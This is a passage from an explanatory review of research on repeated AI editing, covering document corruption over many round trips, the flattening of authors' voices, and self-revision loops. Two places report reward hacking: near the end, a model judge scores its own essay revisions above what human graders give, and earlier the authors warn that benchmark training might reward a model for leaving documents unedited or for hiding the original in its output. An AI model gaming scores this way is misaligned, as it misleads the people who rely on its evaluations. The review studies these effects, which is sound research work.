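| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after the first round trip but were 16 points apart after the tenth, so a short test can be a poor predictor of how a model performs over many round trips.

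Python code was the main exception. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 passes, and 17 of the 19 models managed this for Python. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. A plausible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that developers can train models on code by running it and rewarding what works, while most documents have no such automatic check. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 also did somewhat better on repetitive, structured files than on ordinary prose. Each field has its own scoring program, so some of these differences may come from stricter scoring in some fields.

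GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% after one round trip. If every round trip did the same proportional damage, ten would leave

$$0.943^{10} \approx 0.56$$

or 56%. The actual figure was 71.5%, so the damage slows down. The first round trip cost 5.7% of the score, and the tenth cost less than 1% of what was left.

Repetition probably explains part of this. Each document has only five to ten pairs of edits, so most chains repeat some before the end. Laban and colleagues tested the effect with chains that used the same pair ten times. GPT-5.4 finished those at 87.1%, compared with 66.9% when the edits varied, although the two kinds of chain were nearly level after the first round trip. The other three models tested showed similar gaps of 18 to 23 points. A document that goes back and forth between the same two forms can settle into a nearly stable cycle, much as repeated paraphrases do. Varied requests are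 therefore likely to damage a document more than the same request repeated.

Slower damage still adds up. In longer runs, GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9% after 20 passes to 66.2% after 50 and 58.7% after 100. Polished abstracts soon stop changing, but these documents were still getting worse after the model had repeated every available edit several times.

Longer documents degraded more. Laban and colleagues cut five documents to different lengths and gave them to GPT-5.4 without distractors. At 1,000 tokens, the average score was 97.3% after two passes and 91.4% after 20. At 10,000 tokens, the scores were 90.1% and 59.9%. They describe the effect of length as snowballing, which overstates it. The gap between the shortest and longest versions grew from 7 points to 32, but the number of passes grew tenfold, so the ordinary accumulation of errors is enough to explain it.

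Distractor files had a similar delayed effect. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two passes and by 6.3 points after 20.

Results were much worse in a small trial with photographs, where the best image models scored about 30% after 20 passes. Some of that loss was unavoidable. One edit redraws the photograph in the style of Van Gogh, and even a perfect model couldn't recover the original details from the painting alone.

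### A few very bad round trips

Average scores fall smoothly, but the scores of individual documents fall mostly in large drops. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points. Such failures account for 81% of all the drops in score for GPT-5.4, and for between 83% and 97% for the other 18 models.

By their figures, critical failures lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 26.4 points per run, and smaller errors lowered it by 6.3. Only 55% of runs had a critical failure, so those runs lost about 48 points each to such failures (26.4 divided by 0.55). A typical document was therefore probably either more than 90% intact or about half ruined, and few would have scored close to the average of 71.5%.

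Smaller errors lower every model's score by about 3 to 8 points per run. The better models stand out because they have fewer critical failures and have them later. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 20 passes without a critical failure in 62% of its runs, while GPT-4o did so in 4%. The comparison of smaller errors slightly favors the weak models, though, because once a document has lost most of its content, further errors can't lower its score much.

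Checking only the first few edits can be misleading. GPT-5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip in 14% of runs, but about three quarters of the runs that eventually had one would have passed a check at that point. The risk falls with time. In each of the last four round trips, an average of about 4% of the runs with no earlier critical failure had their first. This is probably because some documents are easier than others and the difficult ones fail early, which would also help explain why the average damage slows.

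Some of the damage was temporary. GPT-5.4's drops add up to 32.7 points per run, but the net loss was 28.5, so other passes must have raised the score by about 4 points. The score probably rose because a later pass sometimes repaired a formatting error that had made part of the document unreadable to the scoring program.

### Missing entries and wrong entries

Laban and colleagues also separated *deletion*, where content disappears, from *corruption*, where it is still there but wrong. In 38 of the fields, they could count the main elements of a document, such as the entries in a ledger. If the original has $n_0$ elements, the later version has $n_k$, and $s$ is the score, then

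$$\text{coverage} = \min\left(\frac{n_k}{n_0}, 1\right), \qquad \text{deletion} = 1 - \text{coverage}, \qquad \text{corruption} = \text{coverage} - s$$

If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 and scores 75%, deletion accounts for 10 points of the loss and corruption for the other 15.

Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, the two weakest models, compared with only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger models do less damage overall, but a larger share of it is hard to see. A reader can quickly notice that a ledger has shrunk by a third, but has to compare it with the original to find a wrong amount.

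The method can misclassify one kind of error as the other, because a model that drops ten entries and invents ten others leaves the count unchanged. A second analysis labelled individual failures by type and found a smaller difference between models. Deletion made up 28% of the failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o.

### Do reversible edits resemble real work?

People rarely split a ledger into ten files just to merge it again, but each half of the round trip is a reasonable request by itself, and the model is given no information about the other half. The edits are also unusually demanding, which is a more serious difference from ordinary use. Laban and colleagues chose changes that affect much of the document, while much everyday editing corrects a date or rewrites one clause. A chain of 20 small corrections would probably do less harm.

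In other ways the test is too easy. The instructions are precise and exclude subjective requests such as "improve the style", because nobody could write an exact reverse for them. The scoring also misses any error that the return pass cancels. If the model files a train ticket under food, the merged ledger will still be perfect, but the person who wanted the expenses sorted by category got a wrong answer. Half-finished edits are also easier to undo. When GPT-5.4 judged 12,409 individual passes, it classed 94% as attempts to follow the instruction, but about one pass in six carried out only part of it.

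Microsoft Research's follow-up of 15 May 2026, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test and cautions against reading the scores as a measure of task success or of what users experience. It adds that commercial products can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools, which is reasonable, but it gives no measurements of how much these help.

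There is no human baseline. A person asked to retype a 4,000-token ledger 20 times would make mistakes too. But people editing a file usually change only the part that needs changing, which raises the question of whether a model could do the same.

### Would targeted edits avoid the damage?

In the main experiment, the model had to write out every file again in full. Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models a basic *harness*, software that let them read, write and delete files, run Python code and declare the task finished. The harness lowered scores by an average of 6 points after 20 passes. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and GPT-4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%.

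The real disadvantage of using tools may be larger than that. The harness showed a model only the names of the distractor files, so the model could leave them closed. GPT-5.4 opened 16% of them. Without tools or distractors, it scored 77.8%, nearly 10 points higher than with tools.

The best-known objection came from the software developer Simon Willison in the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. He pointed out that a tool for writing whole files still makes the model regenerate the entire text, so the harness didn't fix the original problem. Modern coding agents can instead specify a short passage and its replacement, and ordinary software leaves the rest of the file untouched. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) lists commands to replace and insert text among the editing tools that Claude, Qwen and Gemini models used. Willison acknowledged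 that a good model could make replacements through Python. GPT-5.4 used only code for 45% of its edits, but it wrote out the files itself for another 49%.

Targeted edits could introduce fewer copying errors than regenerating the whole document. Suppose, for illustration, that a model miscopies one token in 100,000. If it regenerates a 4,000-token document 20 times, it copies 80,000 tokens and has a 55% chance of making at least one error. If it instead makes 20 edits of 50 tokens each, it writes 1,000 tokens and the chance is 1%.

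Most of the loss in DELEGATE-52 comes from round trips that go badly wrong, and scattered small errors cause little of it. Replacing short passages helps little when the task is to sort every entry in a ledger into a new file. A tool that moves text without retyping it would suit that task better. One developer on Hacker News asked for such a tool, complaining that comments vanish when a coding agent moves part of a function to another file. Others there doubted that search-and-replace is more accurate than a full rewrite with current models, and thought agents use it mainly because it is faster and cheaper.

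Direct comparisons are still scarce. *PatchWrite* (2026) confines each change to a range of lines and keeps it only if the manuscript passes automatic checks. In a test on 24 short manuscripts with eight kinds of fault, it scored 1.00 for preserving earlier work, while rewriting whole sections scored 0.00. The edits were scripted, so the test shows that the mechanism works but gives little evidence of how well a model would use it.

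Targeted tools also can't stop a model from choosing the wrong target. *EditPPT* (2026) tested a slide editor in which a dispatcher hands each job to one of five specialist agents. A single agent running on GPT-6 Luna with all 37 tools changed 98 slides that it should have left alone, compared with 9 for the full system. Most of these mistakes came from requests to change every slide that met some condition. Without a check of the slides after each edit, the preservation score fell by only 2.1 points.

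A better harness may be the most effective way to prevent the rare disasters. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (2026) compared three set-ups for converting legislation into XML, a structured file format. Scores varied most when a single agent kept all its intermediate work in one long context. Only the most elaborate set-up, in which several agents passed saved results to one another and could resume from checkpoints, eliminated the very low scores. However, each document was converted only once, and nobody seems to have published a test of 20 successive edits under a harness like this. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a benchmark for office documents, also leaves chained edits to a future extension.

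DELEGATE-52 scores for models released since April 2026 don't seem to be public, so the 25% loss describes the best models of that spring. Newer models very likely do better, because OpenAI's models went from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Developers could also train models on the benchmark's round trips, as Laban and colleagues suggest. They warn that this might reward a model for leaving the document unedited or for hiding a copy of the original in its output. Either would earn a high score without any useful work.

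## What happens to an author's voice and to variety between authors?

One pass of machine revision usually makes a text more formal and less personal, and tends to make texts by different people more alike. The author's traits become harder to recognise but don't disappear. Nearly all the direct evidence concerns a single pass. Experiments with repeated passes suggest that further losses depend on how much freedom the instruction gives the model.

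### How far rewriting narrows the range of styles

An author's voice can't be checked item by item, so researchers measure features of style and how much they vary between texts. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) does this with more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. Almost nine in ten of those texts belong to an analysis of trends over time. The experiments used far fewer texts, but they are better evidence of what a model does because they compare the same texts before and after rewriting.

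For the main experiment, Sourati and colleagues drew 1,000 computer-science abstracts and 1,000 stories from a Reddit writing forum, all from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote them under instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". Each text received a complexity score, which averages five measures. Four concern vocabulary, including the share of distinct words and the number of words that occur only once, and the fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. If $c_i$ is the score of text $i$ and $\bar{c}$ the average over $n$ texts, the variance is

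$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - \bar{c})^2$$

A low variance means that the texts are all about equally complex.

Sourati and colleagues report that rewriting reduced this variance by 21% to 50%. The largest reduction was in Reddit stories rephrased by Llama, where it fell from 0.0091 to 0.0045. Because variance is in squared units, these percentages make the change look bigger than it is. Measured by standard deviation, the spread of styles narrowed by 11% to 29%.

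The variance fell significantly in ten of twelve combinations of model, instruction and dataset. When Llama rewrote the abstracts for better grammar, the variance rose by 23%, just short of statistical significance. In further tests, all three models reduced the variation among speeches from the US Congress, but GPT-3.5 left the variance of student essays almost unchanged when it rephrased them.

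Complexity is also only a small part of voice. Two writers can have the same complexity score and sound nothing alike, and the share of distinct words depends partly on a text's length. Readers would be more likely to notice the changes in word choice. Rewritten texts contained fewer pronouns, swear words and conversational markers such as "yeah" and "um", and more words for positive emotions. In most of these categories, authors also differed less from one another after rewriting.

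### Have texts grown more alike since 2022?

To see whether the same thing is happening outside the laboratory, Sourati and colleagues calculated the variance month by month in three collections. The abstracts and Reddit stories ran from January 2018 to November 2024, and articles from the local news site Patch ran to November 2023. The variance declined in all three after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It had already been falling in the abstracts, but the monthly decline there became nearly three times as steep.

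Only Patch showed a sudden drop at the launch itself. That drop is hard to attribute to the chatbot, because people took it up gradually, and a change in how the site worked could have had the same effect.

Sourati and colleagues also estimated the share of each month's texts that were machine-written, and tested whether adding this share to past variance improved predictions of later variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile, because the test uses values from the previous 20 months and so has to fit 41 coefficients to 62 months of data.

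Even a reliable prediction wouldn't establish the cause, since the topics and the people posting could have changed over the same years. The experiments show that models can narrow the range of styles, and the trends are what one would expect if many people were using models. We still don't know how much of the decline comes from the models.

### Can a program still recognise the author's traits?

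Some of the datasets pair a person's writing with facts about the writer, such as age, gender or answers to a personality questionnaire. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to infer these traits from the original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. The classifiers' F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses, fell by about six points on average.

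Six points sounds small, but the classifiers weren't far above chance to begin with. The last column below gives the share of that advantage over chance that disappeared:

| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Chance | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
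| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

These percentages probably overstate how much information the rewriting destroyed. The classifiers were trained only on original texts, so a general change of style could cause errors even where the clues survived. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem with their rephrased hospital notes by training a new program on each round's output.

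A separate analysis doesn't have this weakness, because it is based on known links between words and traits in the rewritten texts. Some links weakened. For example, men used fewer words for negative emotions than women in the original speeches, and rewriting removed most of that difference. Other links, such as the one between neuroticism and negative emotion, remained intact.

However, several of the links that Sourati and colleagues count as lost hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use, for example, fell from 0.064 to 0.055, so it was no longer statistically significant, but little information was lost.

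The classifiers also erred in particular directions, more often labelling authors as older, male, Democratic, less empathetic and more concerned with morality after rewriting. A different label from a classifier trained on congressional speeches doesn't mean the text has become partisan, but a recruiter or clinician who relied on such software could draw the wrong conclusion about a person. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that weaker clues may help someone who wants to avoid profiling.

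### Human and machine revisions of the same essays

People also change their texts when they revise, so a fair test of a model compares its revisions with human ones. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021. An expert had commented on each first draft, and the student had then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

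The students kept most of their vocabulary when they revised, while the models replaced much more of it. Measured by word frequencies, GPT-5-mini's general revisions were nearly three times as far from the first drafts as the students' own revisions. The models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives, while the students rarely changed their use of any part of speech by more than 5%. One student had introduced the technology by comparing it to something out of *Back to the Future*. Gemini's expanded version replaced the reference to the film with "futuristic fiction".

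Abdulhai and colleagues then computed an embedding of each draft and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in different directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further, mostly in the same direction, into an area that contained no human essays.

The plotting method may account for part of this pattern. It picks the directions in which the texts differ most, so any consistent difference between human and machine writing will tend to stand out. The plot also cannot show whether the essays moved towards a shared opinion or just a more formal style.

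Abdulhai and colleagues emphasise that the shift occurred even when they asked for minimal edits or grammar corrections. But for the edits they label "minimal", they told the model to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which is a request for a full rewrite.

The grammar prompt was limited to grammar, and it changed the essays much less. In one set of embeddings, Gemini and GPT-5-mini moved essays by 0.04 to 0.05 on average under the grammar prompt and by 0.24 to 0.35 under the "minimal" one. In another set, their grammar edits moved essays by about 0.01 without the expert's comments and by 0.03 to 0.04 with them. Those comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so including them combined an instruction to correct only the grammar with advice on improving the content.

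Even small shifts can damage an argument. One student argued that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. Claude's grammar edit reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, which no longer followed, and removed "perhaps". Abdulhai and colleagues give such changes as examples but don't count them, so it isn't clear how often a grammar edit alters a conclusion.

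### Does rewriting keep the meaning?

Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting preserves the core meaning, while Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that rewriting changes it. Part of the disagreement comes from the instructions. Sourati and colleagues asked for rephrasing, polishing and similar edits. Abdulhai and colleagues supplied expert criticism, and some of their prompts asked the model to expand or finish an essay, so more of the content should change. Under the grammar prompt, where the two studies are most alike, Abdulhai and colleagues' embeddings hardly changed.

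The measures explain some of the remaining differences. Sourati and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on embeddings, and 87% of their rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original. Frias's audit showed that a text can score that high even when its meaning has been reversed, though the audit may have used a different embedding model.

Four members of the team also compared 20 Reddit stories with their rewrites and gave the pairs an average similarity rating of 2.97 out of 3. This evidence is more direct, but the sample is tiny, and a story has no thesis for the model to reverse.

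Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, tested how well embeddings match human judgements of meaning. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers, with three ratings for each pair. Comparing embeddings of whole answers gave a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings, and matching individual sentences with the same embedding model gave 0.61. Embeddings of whole texts are therefore a rough guide to meaning, which weakens both the reassuring findings of Sourati and colleagues and the alarming findings of Abdulhai and colleagues.

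Both conclusions can be largely right, because a rewrite can keep the topic and most of the content while changing the one sentence that states the author's position. Having people write down each essay's main claim before and after revision would test this far better than a similarity score.

### When the model does more of the writing

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 45 wrote unaided and 55 could use GPT-4o-mini as they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, including 12 who refused to let it generate any of their essay. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

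The share of essays that a model judged to take a neutral position was 69% higher among the heavy users than among the unaided writers. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the unaided writers were with theirs. Essays by light users resembled the unaided ones.

The experiment assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to hand over the writing, in which case some of the extra neutral essays would be due to the writers and not the model. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. The difference in voice is easier to believe, because the heavy users had let the model produce much of the text.

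Abdulhai and colleagues compared peer reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Each paper had one review that detection software classed as human-written and one that it classed as machine-written. They report in the abstract that the machine-written reviews gave scores a full point higher, but the averages in the results section are 4.43 and 4.13. That difference of 0.3 is about a seventh of the two-point step between available scores.

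The reviews differed more in what they discussed. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to list clarity as a weakness, while machine-written reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility. Each paper had both kinds of review, so this gap can't come from differences between papers, but it might come from differences between reviewers, since those who leave the work to a model may have other priorities or less time. A model largely wrote the text in these reviews, so the results show what a model discusses when it has no finished draft to revise.

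Other experiments on writing and generating ideas with AI also found less variety, though the average effect is small. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found that people who used AI produced less varied ideas as a group, even where individuals became more creative. The effect was stronger when the task narrowly limited what counted as an answer. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen result with AI would show less variety than one without it about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

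The psychology news site PsyPost reports that the effect also appeared in studies of real-world work. Few of these tasks resemble editing a finished draft, so the figure is a poor guide to what polishing does.

### Does it help if authors use different models?

If every model pulled writing towards the same style, it wouldn't matter which one each author used. Qiu and colleagues found that models differ considerably in style, though less in content. They collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to 279 open-ended questions and compared the answers on 25 measures. For each measure, they calculated the average distance between two answers to the same question from one model ($D_{\text{intra}}$), between answers to the same question from different models ($D_{\text{inter}}$), and between answers drawn at random from all questions and models ($D_{\text{random}}$). They combined these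 into a score:

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

A score $N$ of 1 means that two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 means that they differ as much as random pairs. For whole-text embeddings, the distance was 0.895 between random pairs, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model, so $N$ is (0.895 − 0.176)/(0.895 − 0.101), or 0.91. For opening phrases, $N$ was 0.12. The models gave similar answers but introduced them differently, and their vocabularies also differed in range.

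This fits the earlier evidence that models share ideas more than wording, and it avoids the low baseline of the original *Artificial Hivemind* comparison.

Qiu and colleagues also compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on most measures with newer releases. Answers from different models moved 10% closer together when measured by whole-text embeddings but 10% further apart when measured by sentence matching. Their closing phrases diverged much more. The newer models weren't always the same size as the older ones, so changes in training alone may not explain the trend.

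If revision works the same way, authors will pick up their model's habits of phrasing and lose some of their own voice. They will share those habits only with authors who use the same model. Qiu and colleagues studied answers to questions, mostly from small models, so this still needs testing on edited drafts.

### Do rare and precise words disappear?

An article in The Register in February 2026 popularised the term *semantic ablation* for the idea that each round of AI polishing replaces rare, precise words with common ones. The idea is plausible because models tend to produce typical text, but it combines several claims, some much better supported than others.

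The student essays show that models replace many of an author's words, but it is much less clear that models mainly remove rare words. Sourati and colleagues found a sharp decline in pronouns and conversational markers, which are among the most common words in English. In their monthly data, the average number of words that occurred only once in a text rose after ChatGPT's launch, while the variance fell. This counts against the idea that vocabulary is simply getting poorer, but it doesn't disprove the claim that models mainly remove rare words, because a word can occur once in a text and still be common in the language.

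The instruction also affects the result. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite a story about a captive tied to a chair in twelve ways. The academic version contains the phrase "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained", which is worse for its uncommon words. In plain language, this is "could still turn my body side to side". The concise version is less precise because it no longer mentions that the straps are leather or that they hold the captive's wrists and legs, but the prompt had asked for a shorter text.

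Researchers could test the claim by looking up how common each deleted and inserted word is in everyday English and comparing the averages for every pass. Measuring how many words changed, or how varied the vocabulary is, can't test it.

The idea that *each* polish removes more has the least support. Once a polished abstract stops changing, as most of those polished by GPT-5.5 did within ten passes, further passes don't remove its remaining rare words. In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove argues more broadly that language models are eroding rare grammatical forms and cultural nuance, especially through translation. Her position paper relies on model collapse, not on repeated polishing.

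### What happens to voice after several passes

The reductions in variance after one pass give a rough idea of what could happen over several. Suppose a pass moves every text towards the same typical complexity and keeps a fraction $s$ of its distance from that point. Ignoring chance variation, the variance after $t$ passes is

$$\sigma_t^2 = s^{2t}\,\sigma_0^2$$

A 21% reduction in variance in one pass means $s^2$ is 0.79, so five such passes would leave 31% of the original variance. With a 50% reduction per pass, 3% would remain after five passes.

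These figures are almost certainly too pessimistic for polishing, because the edits shrink with each pass. Wu and colleagues didn't measure whether their polished abstracts had become more alike in style.

The telephone-game experiment suggests that open-ended instructions are more likely to keep reducing differences between texts. Ghafouri and Ferrara's sweetener passages also lost their differences in assertiveness, but all ten were versions of one text, so we can't tell from them what would happen to texts by ten different writers.

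## Does further revision make a text better?

The first round or two of revision often improves a text, but later rounds add little unless the model gets new information about what is wrong. Without that information, a model can introduce nearly as many problems as it fixes. When the same model scores its own revisions, the scores may keep rising after the text has stopped improving.

### Draft, feedback, revision

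In 2023 the prospects for self-revision looked good. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it in response to the criticism. If $x$ is the task, $y_t$ the draft after $t$ rounds and $f_t$ the feedback on it, each round makes two calls to the same model $M$:

$$f_t = M(x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(x, y_0, f_0, \ldots, y_t, f_t)$$

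For each rewrite, the model's input includes the task and every earlier draft, unlike in most of the chains described so far. The loop ends after a set number of rounds (at most four in these experiments) or when the feedback contains a stop signal.

Madaan and colleagues tested repeated revision with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, and scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. On one task, writing a text that used 20 to 30 given words, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and then 49.7 over three rounds, with each gain about half the one before. Specific feedback also helped. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

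Mathematics was the exception, with GPT-4's score rising only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. A model can notice a missing required word much more easily than a wrong step in a plausible argument. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

Two years later, much stronger models still had trouble finding their own mistakes. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems, including law exam questions, essays and mathematics. Each problem came with a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passed only if it satisfied all of them. Four rounds of unguided revision changed the pass rate only slightly, by between −2.5 and +2.6 points depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, went from 29.5% to 31.3%. The strict pass mark hides smaller improvements,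 and the average hides some real ones, such as Claude Opus 4.1's gain of 7.8 points in law.

### Twelve versions

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, ran longer chains, in which a model wrote an answer and then revised it 11 times. They tested four models (GPT-3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) on 50 problems each from scientific ideas, data-science code and olympiad mathematics. After the first turn, the model received only its latest answer and an instruction. Some instructions were vague, such as "improve it" or "make it better". Others were specific requests for a more novel or more practical idea, faster or more readable code, or a mathematical solution with more detail or a different method.

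The step change and the distance from the model's first answer are both cosine distances between embeddings, and neither measures the quality of the ideas. When Claude was asked for novelty, its step change was still 0.21 at turn 12 and its distance from the first answer had reached 0.73. When Llama was asked to "refine" the idea, its step change had fallen to 0.006 by turn 12.

One of Claude's novelty chains began with swarms of small sensors that follow ocean currents. By turn 3 Claude proposed quantum-entangled organisms forming an ocean-sized mind, and by turn 12 the ocean was the universe's unfinished autobiography. A model judge's originality score rose from 6 to 9 out of 10, while its feasibility score fell from 5 to 1. The instruction worked in one sense, because it called for surprise and didn't mention feasibility. When told to make its ideas practical instead, Claude scored close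 to full marks for feasibility and clarity by turn 8.

Code got worse with revision. The stronger models' pass rates on the benchmark's tests were highest on the first turn, at 90% for Claude in one condition, and often fell to nearly zero by turn 4. When the instructions were vague, Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length. The set-up partly explains these results, because the model no longer had the problem statement and couldn't check what the program was supposed to do. But passing the tests didn't guarantee good code. One of Llama's plotting programs passed on ten of its twelve turns while the judge's score for readability fell from 8 to 2.

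The opposite happened in mathematics. Llama's accuracy rose from 7% to 41% on average across the instructions, and to 82% when the instruction was to elaborate on each step. With vague instructions, it reached between about 16% and 44%. Writing out more steps could plausibly help a model find a mistake. But 82% is surprisingly high for a small model on problems chosen for their difficulty, and the grader was a Gemini model that saw all twelve attempts at once. The result would be much more convincing if a program had compared the final answers.

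The gains came earlier in *GIER* (Dewri, 2025), where the model scored its own answer against written descriptions of possible faults, explained the scores and then revised. Most measures stabilised by the third of five rounds. One task was to select the sentences in a privacy policy that answer a question. GPT-4.1 found 66% of the relevant sentences by the end, up from 45%, but the share of its selections that were relevant fell from 68% to 53%. It also answered 33 of the 50 questions that had no answer in the policy, up from 21. The samples were small (100 per task), but they illustrate how revision can improve a text on one measure and damage it on another.

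### Repairs and breakages

For answers that are either right or wrong, revision works like the two-version chain. If every round corrects the same share $r$ of the wrong answers and spoils the same share $b$ of the right ones, accuracy settles at $r/(r+b)$. Revision lowers the accuracy of a model that starts above that level, even if $r$ is larger than $b$.

The rates rarely stay constant. In *SEPAL* (2026), a team of models revised its answers in response to a critic. The first round repaired 6.5% of all answers and broke 3.2%, which raised accuracy from 72.6% to 75.9%. It repaired about 24% of the wrong answers and broke 4.4% of the right ones. If those rates had held, accuracy would eventually have reached 84%, but after four rounds it was only 76.3%. The team probably fixed the easy errors first, leaving later rounds with the ones it couldn't find.

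A wrong draft can also mislead the model trying to correct it. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models reasoning problems, with or without a wrong solution in the prompt, and told them to verify any solution before writing their own. On ten hard problems from a mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B was right 52% of the time without the wrong solution and 18% with it. Stronger models were much less affected. On the same problems, GPT-5 fell from 88.8% to 88.1% and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%, though GPT-5 lost about 6 points on two other problem sets.

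Cheng and colleagues tested what the models took from the wrong solution by using a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree of arithmetic operations, so a program can count the changes needed to turn one tree into another. When the models had read a wrong solution, their trees needed fewer changes to match it than when they started from scratch. Even when the models were told that the solution was wrong, their accuracy still dropped sharply on most tasks.

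When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy declined with each round. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer from several independent attempts, steadily improved. The comparison favours voting somewhat, because voting pools many attempts, while the revision figure is an average over individual chains of revisions. But pooling doesn't explain why revision made the answers less accurate than the model's first attempts.

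*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) also found that gains from repeated self-revision ran out immediately, and it recommends using the computing time for independent attempts or outside checks instead. Having a second model do the revising didn't produce lasting gains either, even though the two models made different errors on about 30% of the questions.

Voting can pick the most common answer to a numerical or multiple-choice question, but ten drafts of an essay will all be different, so a judge has to choose the best one. In an automated loop, the judge is usually the model that wrote the drafts or another model.

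### When the judge is the same model

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested such a loop against human readers. They started with 23 personal essays students had written for college applications. One model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both judge and author under different prompts. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Both roles had a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style. Three people from a team of 23 with humanities backgrounds graded each version using the same rubric, and nobody graded two versions from the same chain of revisions.

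With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. This is called *reward hacking*, when a system raises the score it is optimizing without getting better at what the score should measure. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each version without the earlier rounds in its prompt, and those scores stayed close to the human ones. So the model could grade the essays, but something about including the earlier rounds changed its scores.

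The researchers gave the judge and the author either one or three previous rounds each. When the judge and the author received the same number, the gap between the judge and humans was clear, and it was widest when both received three. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers' explanation is that a shared history leads the judge and the author to misread the rubric in the same way.

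A simpler possibility is that the judge kept to its own earlier scores, a problem that *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines. Anchoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gap was still not significant in one mismatched setting where the judge received three rounds of history. But with only 23 essays per setting, the comparison could easily have missed a real gap.

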